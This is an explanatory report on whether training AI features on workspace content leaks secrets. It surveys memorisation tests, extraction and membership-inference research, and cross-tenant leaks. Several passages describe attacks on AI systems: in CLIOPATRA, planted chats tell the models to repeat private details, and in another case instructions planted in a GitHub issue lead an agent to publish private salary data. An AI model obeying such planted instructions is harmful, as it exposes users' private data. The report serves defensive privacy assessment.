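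In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked their own copy of Clio by adding fake chats that resembled a target's chat. This could produce a group that was large enough for Clio to keep but contained only one real chat. The fake chats also included instructions that made the models repeat private details.

The researchers used 100 invented medical chats as targets and mixed each with 1,000 real chats about other topics. When they knew only a person's age, gender and one symptom, they identified the correct disease in 34% to 71% of cases, depending on which models ran Clio. Guessing without Clio's output was right 22% of the time. In another test, the chats were from companies asking for help building an app. The researchers knew the company's name and the type of app, and recovered a secret access key from 56 of 100 chats.

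The attack became much harder as the number of chats grew. With 100,000 chats and Claude models, it revealed the disease of only 2% of the targets, even with an attacker assumed to know five symptoms. But every answer it did produce was right. In the smaller test, Clio's final check flagged none of the 163 group descriptions that revealed a target's disease.

A minimum number of customers has a similar weakness if anyone can open a free account, because fake customers could help a secret phrase reach the minimum. A vendor could make this harder by counting only established, paying customers.

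The researchers also tested URANIA, a similar system that provides differential privacy. It adds random noise to set a mathematical limit on how much any one chat can affect the result. With the stronger of two privacy settings, 15% to 51% of the attack's answers were right, compared with 100% for Clio. With the weaker setting, 58% to 100% were right. The noise also makes the summaries less useful.

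Another defense is to avoid free text. OpenAI sorts chats into predefined categories and publishes only results that combine data from at least 100 users. Annamalai and colleagues think this makes it unlikely that an attacker could extract arbitrary text, though rare combinations of categories might still identify someone. For Calder, a label such as "sales work item" is likewise safer than a written summary because the label can't include a price.

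Anthropic acknowledged the risk and told the researchers it was exploring better filters and tighter access. In August 2026 it reported that outside testers had failed to re-identify any users of Clio, which it now calls Anthropic Insights. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit didn't consider outsiders who plant chats and then read the published summaries. Even if the audit didn't cover this attack, the attack could still be impractical among millions of real chats.

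### Questions for the vendor

Vendors sometimes share more detail on request. Atlassian's security chief, Cross, in *New 'Rovo: Atlassian's Secure AI Architecture Whitepaper v2'*, announced a paper that customers can download from the company's trust portal, possibly after signing a non-disclosure agreement. His list of contents includes data flows and encryption but doesn't mention de-identification or frequency thresholds, so a customer should ask about those directly:

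| Question | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|
| Does any model train on sentences from our content? | A list of the models, showing which train on sentences and which only on labels, numbers or short phrases |
| What do you remove besides personal details? | Specific categories, such as company names, prices, launch dates, codenames and passwords |
| How much does your detector miss? | Recall for each category, measured recently on realistic tickets in the languages we use |
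| How many customers must use a phrase before you keep it? | A number, with rules for related companies and free accounts |
| Does that minimum apply to everything you derive from our content? | A written yes, or a list of exceptions |
| Who has tried to identify customers from what you keep? | An outside test that allowed web search and planted content, with the number of successful attempts |

If a vendor can answer only one of these questions, the one about sentences is the most useful, because a vendor that trains only on labels and counts needs much less evidence that its detectors work.

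Calder could also ask for a demonstration that puts no real secrets at risk. It could write 20 fake tickets, each with an invented codename, price and cause of failure, and ask the vendor to return exactly what its training datasets would keep. A large vendor might not do this for a company of 40 people, but it could publish one demonstration for all its customers. Atlassian already has an example ticket on its website and would only need to add a price and a codename.

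## Measuring how much a model memorizes from workspace text

A demonstration with fake tickets would show Calder what text reaches a vendor's training data, but not how much of it the model memorizes. A model memorizes a text when its weights store that particular text, not just its general patterns, so that someone can later reproduce or detect it.

Suppose a vendor fine-tunes a language model on tickets, including one where Calder's engineer pasted the password for Northgate's database into a comment. Researchers have developed several ways to find out whether the model has memorized the password.

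### Extraction, membership inference and exposure

Verbatim extraction is the most direct test. The tester gives the model the beginning of a training text and checks whether the model continues it word for word. Researchers commonly use 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) for the beginning and 50 for the continuation, according to *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026). For Calder's comment, the beginning would be the sentence that leads up to the password.

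Older studies usually had the model pick the most likely next token each time, which gives one answer per prompt. Many products instead choose among likely tokens at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) therefore uses "probabilistic extraction", which measures how likely the model is to produce the text being tested. *PrivacyGuard* (2025), a framework for privacy audits, converts this into the chance that the text appears at least once in a given number of attempts. If a model gives a password 1% of the time, the older test would probably miss it, but the password has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts.

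Membership inference tests whether a text was in the training data. In the simplest version, the tester measures how well the model predicts the text and assumes the model trained on it if the predictions are unusually good. Membership inference is generally easier than extraction. In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues found cases where membership inference scored 0.97 (0.5 is guesswork) even though they couldn't extract any of the training texts. So even if a vendor is right that its model never repeats customers' text, an outsider might still be able to tell whose text it trained on.

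Exposure measures how much easier a model makes it to guess a secret, even if it never writes the secret out.

### The planted-secret test

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, introduced exposure along with a way to test for it. The tester invents a secret at random, such as a six-digit code, and puts it into the training data a known number of times. After training, the tester ranks every possible code by how likely the model finds it and calculates:

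exposure = log₂|R| − log₂(rank)

R is the set of possible secrets, and |R| is its size. A six-digit code has a million possible values, so log₂|R| is about 19.9.

| Rank of the planted code | Exposure | Guesses needed with the model's help |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.9 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 1,000 |
| 500,000 | 1.0 | 500,000, about the same as without the model |

Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses needed to find the secret. The maximum depends on how many secrets are possible, so an exposure of 10 means something different for a six-digit code than for a four-digit code, whose maximum is 13.3. Even a top-ranked secret may not appear in the model's output. In one of Carlini and colleagues' experiments, the planted number ranked first out of a billion, but the model's most likely first digit was wrong, so a user who let the model finish the sentence wouldn't have seen the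 number.

The researchers tried the test on Smart Compose, Google's feature for finishing sentences in emails, which was trained on the emails of millions of users. They inserted random phrases among about a billion training sequences. The model showed no measurable memorization of phrases that appeared once or a few times. Even when a phrase appeared 10,000 times, its exposure reached only about 10, too low for the researchers to extract it.

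Carlini and colleagues got a much worse result with emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company whose internal mail US regulators published. They trained a separate small model on each of several employees' emails and looked for real credit card and social security numbers. They extracted three of the ten numbers they list. They had removed quoted replies and company-wide emails before training, so a vendor that trained on whole threads would give its model more copies of each secret.

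The size of the training set probably explains much of the difference. Each Enron model processed a few megabytes of text many times, whereas Smart Compose had a huge amount of text and processed each phrase less often. A model trained on text from all of a large vendor's customers would be closer to Smart Compose in this respect, and a model tuned on one team's pages would be closer to the Enron models. Both experiments used a type of model that vendors have since largely replaced, so the method is more useful today than the figures.

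### Why workspaces repeat themselves

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine, 2025) summarizes findings made by 2023 that language models reproduce more training text when the text appears more often in the training data, the model is larger, or the tester prompts the model with a longer opening from the text. Training on the same data several times has a similar effect to repeating text within the data.

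Workspaces contain a lot of repetition. Teams write tickets from templates, email replies quote the messages they answer, and people copy an old ticket when a similar problem comes up. Suppose a colleague replies to the engineer's comment by email, quoting it, and someone later copies the ticket for another clinic. Northgate's password is now in three places. If the vendor trains a model on all three copies and goes over the data four times, the password appears in training twelve times.

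A vendor can remove duplicates before training, but a filter that looks only for identical tickets would miss a copy with a changed title. To catch that copy, the filter would have to compare shorter passages, which would also let it find quoted replies.

### Secrets that a model can't work out

Recent experiments show that counting copies isn't enough to measure memorization. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, OpenAI researchers Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 20-billion-parameter model to classify bank customers' questions and include a four-digit reference code in each answer. In one version of the training data, the customer's question also contained the code, while in the other, the question said "[redacted]" and only the answer contained it.

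The researchers then hid the code and checked how highly the model ranked it among all 10,000 possible codes. When the code had been visible in the question during training, the typical code still ranked below 4,000th place after 64 copies, because the model had learned to copy whatever code it found in the question. When the code had been redacted, the model could get the answer right only by remembering which code belonged to which customer, and 16 copies were enough to put the typical code first.

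This matters for de-identification because a filter can catch a password in one place and miss it in another. Suppose a vendor trains a model to write replies to tickets. If the filter removes Northgate's password from the ticket but leaves it in the engineer's reply, the model can't copy the password from the ticket and has to memorize it. Partial redaction could therefore be worse than none. The vendor can avoid this by filtering most strictly the text that the model learns to write.

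*TRAP* (Ustaomeroglu, Xu et al., 2026) found the same tendency in another setting. Models were fine-tuned on invented job applications to produce a number for each applicant. When a simple rule linked the number to the rest of the application, the models learned the rule and memorized almost none of the individual numbers. When the rule was too hard to learn, they memorized the numbers instead. A random password follows no rule, and a model couldn't infer Northgate's price of €9 a user from the bug report. Template text carries much less risk because it is easy to predict, even though it appears far more often.

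### Timing, training length and model size

The same number of copies can look safe or dangerous depending on when they appear in training. Schwarzschild and colleagues placed eight copies of each code either early or late in training. They also varied the learning rate, which sets how much each step changes the weights. When the rate was constant, the typical code ranked about 780th with early copies and first with late copies. When the rate fell during training, the order reversed, and the typical code ranked about 23rd with early copies and about 4,000th with late copies.

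How well a model memorizes a secret also depends on the other secrets in its training data. The typical planted code ranked about 1,000th when every code appeared four times, but the typical four-copy code ranked first when the researchers mixed in codes with more copies. A vendor therefore can't establish from one experiment that, say, four copies of a password are safe.

Longer training generally increases memorization. Developers often test a model on text it hasn't trained on and stop when its predictions there no longer improve. *Early Detection and Reduction of Memorisation for Domain Adaptation and Instruction Tuning* (2025) found significant memorization even before that point. In the experiments by Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, memorization kept rising until the models had trained for about ten times as long as they needed. Stopping on time therefore prevents much of the memorization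 and has no downside, but it helps least with rare, unpredictable details such as passwords.

The evidence on model size has become less clear. *Impact of Fine-Tuning Methods on Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that larger models memorized significantly more when fine-tuning changed their weights, but Ustaomeroglu and colleagues found no consistent effect of size when training stopped on time. Most of the models in these studies are much smaller than those in commercial assistants, so both results provide little evidence about the largest models.

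### How much a model can store

A model can memorize only a limited amount of text. To measure the limit, Morris and colleagues trained small language models on random sequences, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them only by storing them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, a model with a billion parameters could hold about 450 megabytes.

Estimates of how much a model can memorize depend on the experiment. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), which had models memorize random labels, estimated only about 0.8 bits per parameter. Even this lower estimate leaves plenty of room for secrets, since a random 12-character password contains about 79 bits.

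Morris and colleagues also found that a model with more training data than it can store relies more on general patterns. With a large enough, deduplicated dataset, the models completed training texts no more often than texts they had never trained on. This is reassuring for a vendor with such a dataset, but it describes the average text, and a model could still memorize a few unusual tickets.

Vendors often fine-tune a model by adding a small set of new weights, called a LoRA adapter, and leaving the original weights unchanged. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) measured adapters the same way and found that most stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per added weight. One adapter with 550,000 weights, about a thousandth as many as the model, could hold about 1.4 million bits, enough for roughly 17,000 random passwords. Keeping the adapter small therefore doesn't by itself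 stop it from memorizing passwords.

The training method made a bigger difference. When Tan and colleagues trained an adapter to reproduce example answers, it stored 92% of the information in planted two-digit secrets and 60% in eight-digit ones. They trained another with reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for good answers it produces itself. That adapter stored none of the secrets, because the model rarely or never produced one and so was never rewarded for it. A vendor that trains only on whether users accepted a suggestion could therefore have a much lower risk than one that trains on the text of tickets, as long as the suggestions contain no secrets.

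### Extraction from models in use

Researchers have also extracted text from finished commercial models. Al Sahili and colleagues describe earlier work that recovered gigabytes of training data from several language models and got ChatGPT to produce training text despite safety training meant to prevent it. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that other researchers have reconstructed some copyrighted books almost completely from models with public weights.

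How much a model memorizes of famous books is a poor guide to how much it memorizes of Jira tickets, because copies and quotations of the books appear all over the internet. These results do show that a model can store very long texts and that safety training doesn't reliably stop it from reproducing them.

Outsiders seldom know what a commercial model trained on, so they have to infer it from the output. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) argues that a match must be long and close enough to make memorization by far the most likely explanation. For workspace text, how distinctive the match is matters as much as its length. If a model wrote "the export runs out of memory", Calder couldn't prove memorization, since thousands of engineers have written something similar. But a model would almost never produce Northgate's random 12-character password by coincidence.

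### Leak rates after fine-tuning on email and records

Al Sahili and colleagues ran an experiment that resembles training on workspace text. They fine-tuned two small models with LoRA on 14,500 ordinary Enron emails and 2,000 emails containing phone numbers, which they repeated up to five times. They then gave each model the text before a phone number and counted how often it produced the right one:

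| Model | 1 copy | 2 copies | 3 copies | 4 copies | 5 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

An attacker could also have used the model's confidence to judge which answers were likely to be right. In pairs of one correct and one incorrect number, confidence was higher for the correct one about 91% of the time.

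These rates probably overstate what the models learned from fine-tuning. The Enron emails have been public for more than 20 years, so some of the numbers may have been in the models' earlier training data, and an email can contain the same phone number twice. The tester also had the exact text that came before each number, which a former employee might have but a stranger usually wouldn't.

*Analyzing Leakage of Personally Identifiable Information in Language Models* (2023) assumed an attacker who knew much less. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on human rights court cases and on Enron emails. They then generated text from it without a prompt and ignored details that the original GPT-2 also produced. The largest version tested this way produced 23% of the personal details in the court cases and 7% of those in the emails. About a third of the details it produced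 were real. The researchers also recovered 16% of the organization names in the court cases, so this kind of leak could reveal customers such as Northgate as well as people.

The attack worked better with a list of candidate names. When the researchers gave the model a sentence with the name masked and 100 possible names, it picked the right one 70% of the time for the court cases and 50% for the emails. A competitor could plausibly make a list of 100 clinics that might be Calder's customers.

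A study of hospital records was much more reassuring. In *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) trained models to write follow-up plans from about 26,000 German discharge reports. Patients' names appeared only in the reports, not in the plans. The researchers gave each model the text preceding a name and counted how many names it got right before and after fine-tuning. A small Llama model got one name right both times. A larger Llama model went from 13 to 8, and a mid-sized Gemma model from 12 to 19. Most of the correct answers after training might have been guesses at common names.

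When the researchers also supplied the first letter, the small Llama model's correct answers rose from 25 to 91, although they covered only 15 different names both times. How often a name appeared explained less than a quarter of the variation in how often the models produced it.

The different results for phone numbers and patients' names are consistent with the OpenAI experiments. Al Sahili and colleagues trained their models on emails containing the phone numbers, whereas Szep and colleagues kept the names out of the text their models learned to write. The studies differ in other ways, so this difference can't be the whole explanation. Still, a customer has reason to ask whether a model learns to write the customer's tickets or only reads them to write something else.

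### Removing duplicates and names

Removing duplicates reduces the risk of leaks. In the GPT-2 study, a detail that appeared twice as often leaked about twice as often. If a vendor's filter cuts three copies of Northgate's password to one, the risk might therefore fall by about two thirds. It won't fall to zero, because some details that appeared only once also leaked.

Removing names has less predictable effects. It protects the names the software finds, but Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information*, found that it can cause a model to memorize other personal details it hadn't memorized before. Adding personal details to the training data increased memorization of other details by up to about 7.5 times. A vendor should retest the model after deleting someone's data, because the deletion could expose someone else.

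Neither method is designed for business secrets. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, by Microsoft researchers Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), points out that a fine-tuned model can reveal a company's plans or policies in different words. Calder would be just as unhappy if a model said that its export tool was "going away in the spring" as if the model quoted the ticket, but a test for exact matches would count only the quotation as a leak.

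Ustaomeroglu and colleagues propose a method for limiting memorization that doesn't require identifying secret words in advance. They train the main model on half of the data and a second model on the other half. Whenever the main model predicts a word with much more confidence than the second, training penalizes the extra confidence, which probably comes from memorizing a particular text. On student essays and clinical cases, this reduced memorization almost to the level of a model that hadn't trained on the data, with little loss of quality.

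That could help with prices and launch dates, which de-identification software often misses. But the method assumes that each secret appears in only one half, and copied tickets would break that assumption. Carlini and colleagues had the same problem in 2018 when they compared two models to find and delete secrets. Their approach missed some secrets and couldn't work for any that appeared in both halves. A vendor would have to put every copy of a ticket in the same half, or at least keep each customer's data together.

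### Search models compared with text generators

A model that ranks search results produces an order or a set of scores, so nobody can make it write out a password. This advantage over a chatbot applies only to models that produce no text. A search box that completes queries, for example, could suggest "Northgate rota" to a stranger if it had learned the phrase.

Exposure and membership inference can still apply to a ranking model, because they need only the scores it gives candidates. *Secrets Everywhere* (2026) used exposure to test models that predict where people will go next. According to the paper, research on memorization has concentrated on language and, more recently, on image generators. Customers therefore have much less evidence about search models than about chatbots, and should be wary of vendors that treat the lack of evidence as proof of safety.

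The search model's training data probably matters more than its type. A model trained only on counts can't memorize a password, but if a model trains on the full text of tickets, someone might still detect that text through its scores.

### Passwords and keys in tickets and chat

GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* explains that people often paste passwords into tickets and messages because something is broken and a colleague needs access quickly. Its figure of 28% for collaboration tools is a share of all the leaks it counted, so a customer can't use it to estimate how many of its own tickets contain a password. The share could be 28% whether one ticket in a hundred contains a password or one in a hundred thousand.

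GitGuardian's report does suggest that people are less careful in private. Internal code repositories were about six times as likely as public ones to contain passwords and keys, and those found on companies' private code servers were also three to four times as likely to still work. Tickets may be similar, but both figures come from code.

The experiments with planted codes are the best evidence that a model could reproduce such a password. Besides four-digit numbers, Schwarzschild and colleagues planted codes that look a lot like access keys, such as "PRJ-TQW7-2KMP", in screenshots for models that read images. When the code was hidden in the screenshot, four copies were enough for the typical code to rank first among 20,000 candidates. The Enron experiment also recovered real credit card numbers. None of these experiments used passwords from real tickets, but a random password should behave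 much like a random code. A password someone made up, such as "Northgate2024", might be easier to guess with or without a model.

Calder can scan its tickets for passwords now, without waiting for better evidence, then remove and change every password it finds. Changing them is the more important step, because an old password won't give anyone access even if a model has memorized it. Offline mode and Northgate's price have no similar fix, so they deserve more attention when Calder decides whether to contribute its text.

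### A test to run before release

A vendor could adapt the planted-secret test to tickets as follows:

1. Decide in advance what result would stop the release.
2. Write fake tickets containing random passwords, codenames, prices and launch dates, and record how many values each secret could have had. Set some of the tickets aside as a comparison group.
3. Add the others to the training data in different numbers of copies. Put some secrets in quoted replies and copied tickets, and spread them across the whole of training.
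4. Filter the data and train the model exactly as for the real release.
5. Give the model the text before each secret, with the secret hidden. Record the secret's exposure, whether it appears in the likeliest answer, and how often it appears in 100 answers chosen at random.
6. Repeat the test with the secret visible and then with a different one in its place, to find out when the model is only copying.
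7. Run the same tests on the model as it was before fine-tuning and on the comparison group, to see what guessing alone would achieve.

The vendor may not need to train an extra model for this test. In the Smart Compose test, planting up to 10,000 copies of a phrase didn't affect accuracy, and fake passwords do no harm in a finished product. Planting some secrets many times and others only a few times should also make the test stricter, since the OpenAI researchers found that secrets with many copies made the others easier to recover.

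If the vendor plants 300 passwords once each and recovers none, it can be 95% confident that the true recovery rate is below about 1%. A 1% rate would still mean 500 leaks if the training data contained 50,000 real passwords. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, the vendor would have to plant about 3,000 passwords and recover none.

Exposure gives stronger evidence from the same number of secrets because it can detect partial memorization. If the planted passwords have no higher exposure than the comparison group, the model has probably learned very little about them. If their exposure is clearly higher but none appear in the model's answers, a more persistent attacker might still recover some, and the vendor should find out why before release.

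Either result applies only to the kinds of secrets and prompts in the test. Schwarzschild and colleagues warn that failing to recover a code with one method doesn't rule out recovering it with another, and that results for neat codes may not carry over to ordinary sentences. To test for Calder's plans, the vendor would also need people or another model to look for paraphrases. To find out whether an outsider could tell that Calder's data was used at all, the vendor would need a test that treats each customer's content as a whole.

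The result also stops being reliable when the vendor trains the model again. Borkar and colleagues found that training on personal details can make a model reproduce similar ones from earlier in training that it hadn't seemed to memorize. In their experiments, this accounted for up to a third of the memorized details. A vendor that updates its model every month should therefore run the test every month, and a customer should ask for the date of the latest test.

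## Keeping one customer's content from reaching another

Suppose one of Calder's competitors uses the same software vendor. If the vendor trains a shared model on both companies' tickets, the competitor might get Calder's plans or Northgate's password from the model's weights. The competitor could also get them without any model training, if the vendor's software fetches a page for the wrong customer.

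### Leaks that don't involve training

Vendors often store many customers' documents in the same databases and search indexes, with a label on each document showing its owner. The software has to check that label whenever it fetches a document. AI features add places where the check can fail, such as connectors, which let an AI application read data in another product, and caches, which keep recent results for reuse.

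On 1 May 2025, Asana, which makes project-management software, launched a connector that used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to link AI applications to other software. UpGuard (2025) reported that on 4 June, Asana found a bug that could expose one organization's data to connector users in other organizations. According to Security Boulevard's *SaaS Security Alert* (2025), Asana estimated that the bug affected about 1,000 customers, and the data at risk included task details, comments and uploaded files. Lyons wrote in The Register that Asana took the connector offline from 5 to 17 June but didn't explain the coding error in its incident report.

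Caches and indexes have also exposed private content. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline because a bug in a caching library had shown some users the titles of other people's chats. In February 2025, the security firm Lasso reported that Microsoft's Copilot could still return content from thousands of GitHub repositories that had been made private, because Bing had cached them while they were public.

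Sometimes the software works as designed but has too much access. AuthZed, which sells permission software, describes an AI agent whose GitHub access token opened private repositories. Instructions planted in an issue (GitHub's version of a ticket) made the agent copy private project details and salary information onto a public page.

In January 2026, a different fault let Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat use emails that companies had labeled confidential, despite policies set to stop Copilot from processing them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) reported that Microsoft blamed a "code issue" affecting emails in the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Customers noticed the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft confirmed it on 18 February. Microsoft said that nobody had seen data they weren't already authorized to see, according to Intelligibberish's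 *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026).

According to Microsoft, the Copilot fault didn't leak data between tenants. It is still a warning for admins who exclude sensitive spaces from data contribution, because those exclusions also depend on the vendor's software applying a setting correctly, which admins can't easily check.

None of these faults came from training. An organization that refuses all training can still suffer any of them.

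### Why leaks through training are hard to trace

If nobody has publicly traced a leak between customers to a trained model, how much that shows about the safety of shared training depends on whether anyone would notice such a leak.

When Asana's connector failed, the company could estimate how many customers were at risk and contact them. A model's weights, however, don't record which ticket influenced which answer. Microsoft researchers Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023) point out in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective* that if a company trains one model on everyone's data, it can trace an answer with certainty only to the dataset as a whole.

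Suppose the competitor asks its assistant how to fix a slow rota export, and the assistant suggests replacing the export with an offline mode. The competitor sees ordinary good advice, and Calder never sees the answer. Even if Calder heard about it, the resemblance wouldn't prove much. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (2026) found that tests based only on similar meaning had trouble distinguishing a company's own data from independent data in the same field.

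If a widely used assistant often wrote out other companies' passwords and customer names, some users would probably recognize them and complain in public. A lack of complaints is therefore reasonable evidence against frequent, word-for-word leaks. It is much weaker evidence against rare leaks and paraphrases, which people would seldom notice. To rule those out, a vendor needs its own tests, such as planting fake secrets in the training data and checking whether the model reproduces them.

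### What a shared model reveals about one contributor

In *Training Data Leakage Analysis in Language Models* (2021), Inan, Ramadan and colleagues measured how often a shared model reproduces text that only one person wrote. They trained a small model to predict the next word on 140 million sentences from 4.4 million Reddit users. They gave it the beginnings of training texts and looked only at its top suggestion for each next word, as if someone kept pressing Tab to accept an autocomplete.

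The model reproduced 3,757 word sequences that appeared in only one user's posts, and 759 of these were at least ten tokens long. Nearly all the long ones came from bots that had posted the same sentence many times, in one case more than 34,000 times.

Bots also post content in workspaces. Calder's monitoring software might open a ticket every night that begins with the same line about Northgate's server. That line would appear thousands of times, but in only one tenant's content, so a vendor that counted occurrences instead of customers would wrongly treat it as common.

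Such counts need a baseline, because a model can predict some text it has never trained on. In a second experiment, Inan and colleagues used a transformer, the type of model behind today's chatbots. Before it trained on the Reddit posts, it already predicted about 116,000 sequences unique to one user, many of them probably fragments of words or phrases copied from earlier in the same post. After training, it predicted about 333,000. Training made users' unique text easier to reproduce, but the increase doesn't show how much of that text was sensitive.

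An outsider may also be able to tell whose data a model trained on without having any of the training text. Kandpal, Pillutla and colleagues (2023), in *User Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, call this "user inference". The attacker collects m other texts by the same author and calculates:

T = (1/m) × Σ log [p(x) / p_ref(x)]

Here p(x) is the probability that the fine-tuned model gives text x, and p_ref(x) is the probability given by a similar model that wasn't trained on the author's data. If T is unusually high, the fine-tuned model was probably trained on that author's data.

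The researchers fine-tuned a small model on three datasets and measured how well T separated contributors from non-contributors. A score of 50% is guesswork.

| Training data | What counts as a user | Number of users | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | Sender | 136 | 88% |
| News articles | Website | 2,839 | 66% |
| Reddit comments | Account | 5,194 | 56% |

The news websites are the closest to tenants, since each publishes one organization's work. The attack works best on users who supply a large share of the data or write distinctively. Adding the same ten-token phrase to all of a Reddit user's comments raised the attack's score from 56% to 65%, so a company's standard email signature could make the company easier to detect.

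Stopping training early didn't help much, because on the news data the attack reached 95% of its final score after 5% of the training. Limiting each user's contribution worked better. For news websites whose articles contained an added phrase, the attack's score fell from 77% when each site contributed 100 articles to almost the level of random guessing when each contributed five.

For most companies, this attack is less worrying than a leaked password. Atlassian's defaults are public, so learning that Calder contributed data would reveal little. That fact would reveal more if, for example, the vendor trained a model only on customers that had reported a security breach. The attacker also needs the model's probabilities, which many assistants don't show.

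### Training on no customer's data

Wutschitz and colleagues use a strict standard for keeping data separate, called "non-interference". Suppose D is all the data in a system, and D_U is the part that a group of users U may read. If two versions of the data, D and D′, differ only in documents that U can't read, U must have the same chance of getting any given answer from both:

If D_U = D′_U, then Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

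In this formula, f is the AI system, x is the question and S is any set of possible answers. If the vendor replaced every page of Calder's wiki with recipes, the competitor's answers would stay the same.

A vendor can meet this standard by not training on customer data and instead retrieving only the pages that the person asking can open.

Wutschitz and colleagues compared this design with fine-tuning. They used GPT-3, a model from 2020, to predict the abstracts of scientific papers from their opening words. The table gives GPT-3's perplexity for 50 abstracts from each of two collections. Lower perplexity means better predictions.

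| Design | Journal articles | Preprints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 without changes | 10.6 | 12.4 |
| One model fine-tuned on everyone's papers | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| A separate model fine-tuned on the authors' papers | 8.50 | 10.6 |
| Retrieval from the authors' papers | 8.42 | 8.45 |

This test favored retrieval and the separate models, because the authors' papers included the one whose abstract the model had to predict. In a larger test on journal articles, the researchers left that paper out. Retrieval from the authors' other papers still did better than the model fine-tuned on everyone's papers, scoring 9.71 compared with 10.6 (lower is better).

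The result suggests that an assistant can learn about Calder from Calder's pages without shared training, though the model is old and predicting an abstract isn't much like handling a support ticket. Retrieval also adapts immediately when someone changes teams and loses access to a page, whereas a fine-tuned model needs retraining.

With this design, the vendor gives up whatever it could have learned from customers' work in general. Answers may also take longer, because the software has to find documents and check permissions first. A faulty permission check can still cause a leak like Asana's.

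### One adapter per tenant

A vendor can also fine-tune a separate adapter, a small set of add-on weights, on each customer's content and turn it on only for that customer's users. Calder's adapter could learn how Calder's staff write tickets, and the model would never use it to answer the competitor's staff.

In *Permissioned LLMs*, Jayaraman, Marathe and colleagues (2025) tested this design with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. They divided each of five datasets into 3 to 10 groups, such as topics, and trained an adapter for each group. Acting as an auditor, they then tried to tell from the model's predictions which adapter was on. They scored at least 0.93 out of 1 on four of the five datasets, where guessing would score 0.5.

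The researchers treat a high score as a sign that the adapters are properly separate, but it also shows that each adapter has learned a lot about its own documents. If the vendor's login and routing software turned on Calder's adapter for a competitor, the competitor might learn a lot about Calder's documents, so the design protects Calder only as long as that software works.

Training and testing an adapter for each customer would probably cost the vendor more than storing them, and the vendor would probably have to repeat that work whenever it replaced the main model. The 550,000-weight adapter that Tan and colleagues tested would take up about a megabyte, so 300,000 of them would fit on an ordinary disk, although larger models need larger adapters. Small customers might not have enough text to train a useful adapter.

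A tenant's adapter can expose restricted content to other people within the same tenant. If the vendor trains Calder's adapter on every page, including the personnel files, the adapter could reveal Tom's performance review to his colleagues. The vendor could avoid this by training the adapter only on pages that everyone at Calder can open.

### Models split by access rights

To use restricted pages as well, the vendor has to divide the training by access rights. Jayaraman and colleagues tried three ways to serve someone who can read several groups of documents:

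- Turn on all the relevant adapters and average their effects. This is cheap, but the adapters interfere with each other, and performance collapsed with more than two.
- Merge the adapters into one in advance. This held up better beyond two groups but still got worse as the number of groups grew.
- Train a new adapter for each combination of groups. This worked best but cost the most computing time.

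The number of combinations can grow very quickly, with up to 1,023 for ten groups of documents. Most companies would use only some of these, but Jayaraman and colleagues still had trouble going beyond a handful of groups. Their method also doesn't support deep hierarchies of access.

Later research hasn't removed these limits. In *PermDoRA* (2026), which tested similar adapters, the auditor's score averaged only 0.65 on three topics. *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that rigidly dividing a model's weights by permission is impractical, because restricted knowledge is mixed with general abilities. This objection applies more strongly to a single divided model than to adapters, which leave the main model intact.

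Dividing the data also leaves less of it for each model, and *DOMBA* (2024) found that training a separate model for each access level can make the models substantially worse as a result. It proposes training two models on documents from different access levels and combining their predictions, so that a word is likely to appear only if both models give it enough probability. This makes a secret in only one set of documents less likely to appear in the output. Copies of the secret in both sets would weaken the protection, as they would in the similar method that Ustaomeroglu and colleagues proposed.

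### Differential privacy and the protected unit

Differential privacy lets a vendor train one shared model on everyone's data but limits how much any one unit of data can affect the result. A unit might be a document, a person or a tenant. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ by one unit, and any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

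A smaller ε means stronger protection. The term δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the main limit doesn't hold. If both are zero, the model learns nothing from the data. Wutschitz and colleagues write that only values of ε up to 1 give meaningful protection in theory, but that values up to 10 have stopped known attacks in practice.

To keep one customer's content from reaching another, the training software limits how much each example can change the model's weights and then adds random noise. The model can still learn patterns that many examples share, but details from a single example are mostly lost in the noise.

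The choice of unit makes a big difference. Suppose a vendor promises ε = 0.01 for each document, and Calder contributes 500 documents. Removing one document can change the probability of a result by a factor of at most e^0.01, or about 1.01. Each further removal can change it by up to the same factor again, so removing all 500 can change it by a factor of at most e^(500 × 0.01) = e^5, or about 148.

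| Documents from one tenant | ε for all of them together | Largest change in probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 times |
| 50 | 0.5 | 1.65 times |
| 500 | 5 | 148 times |
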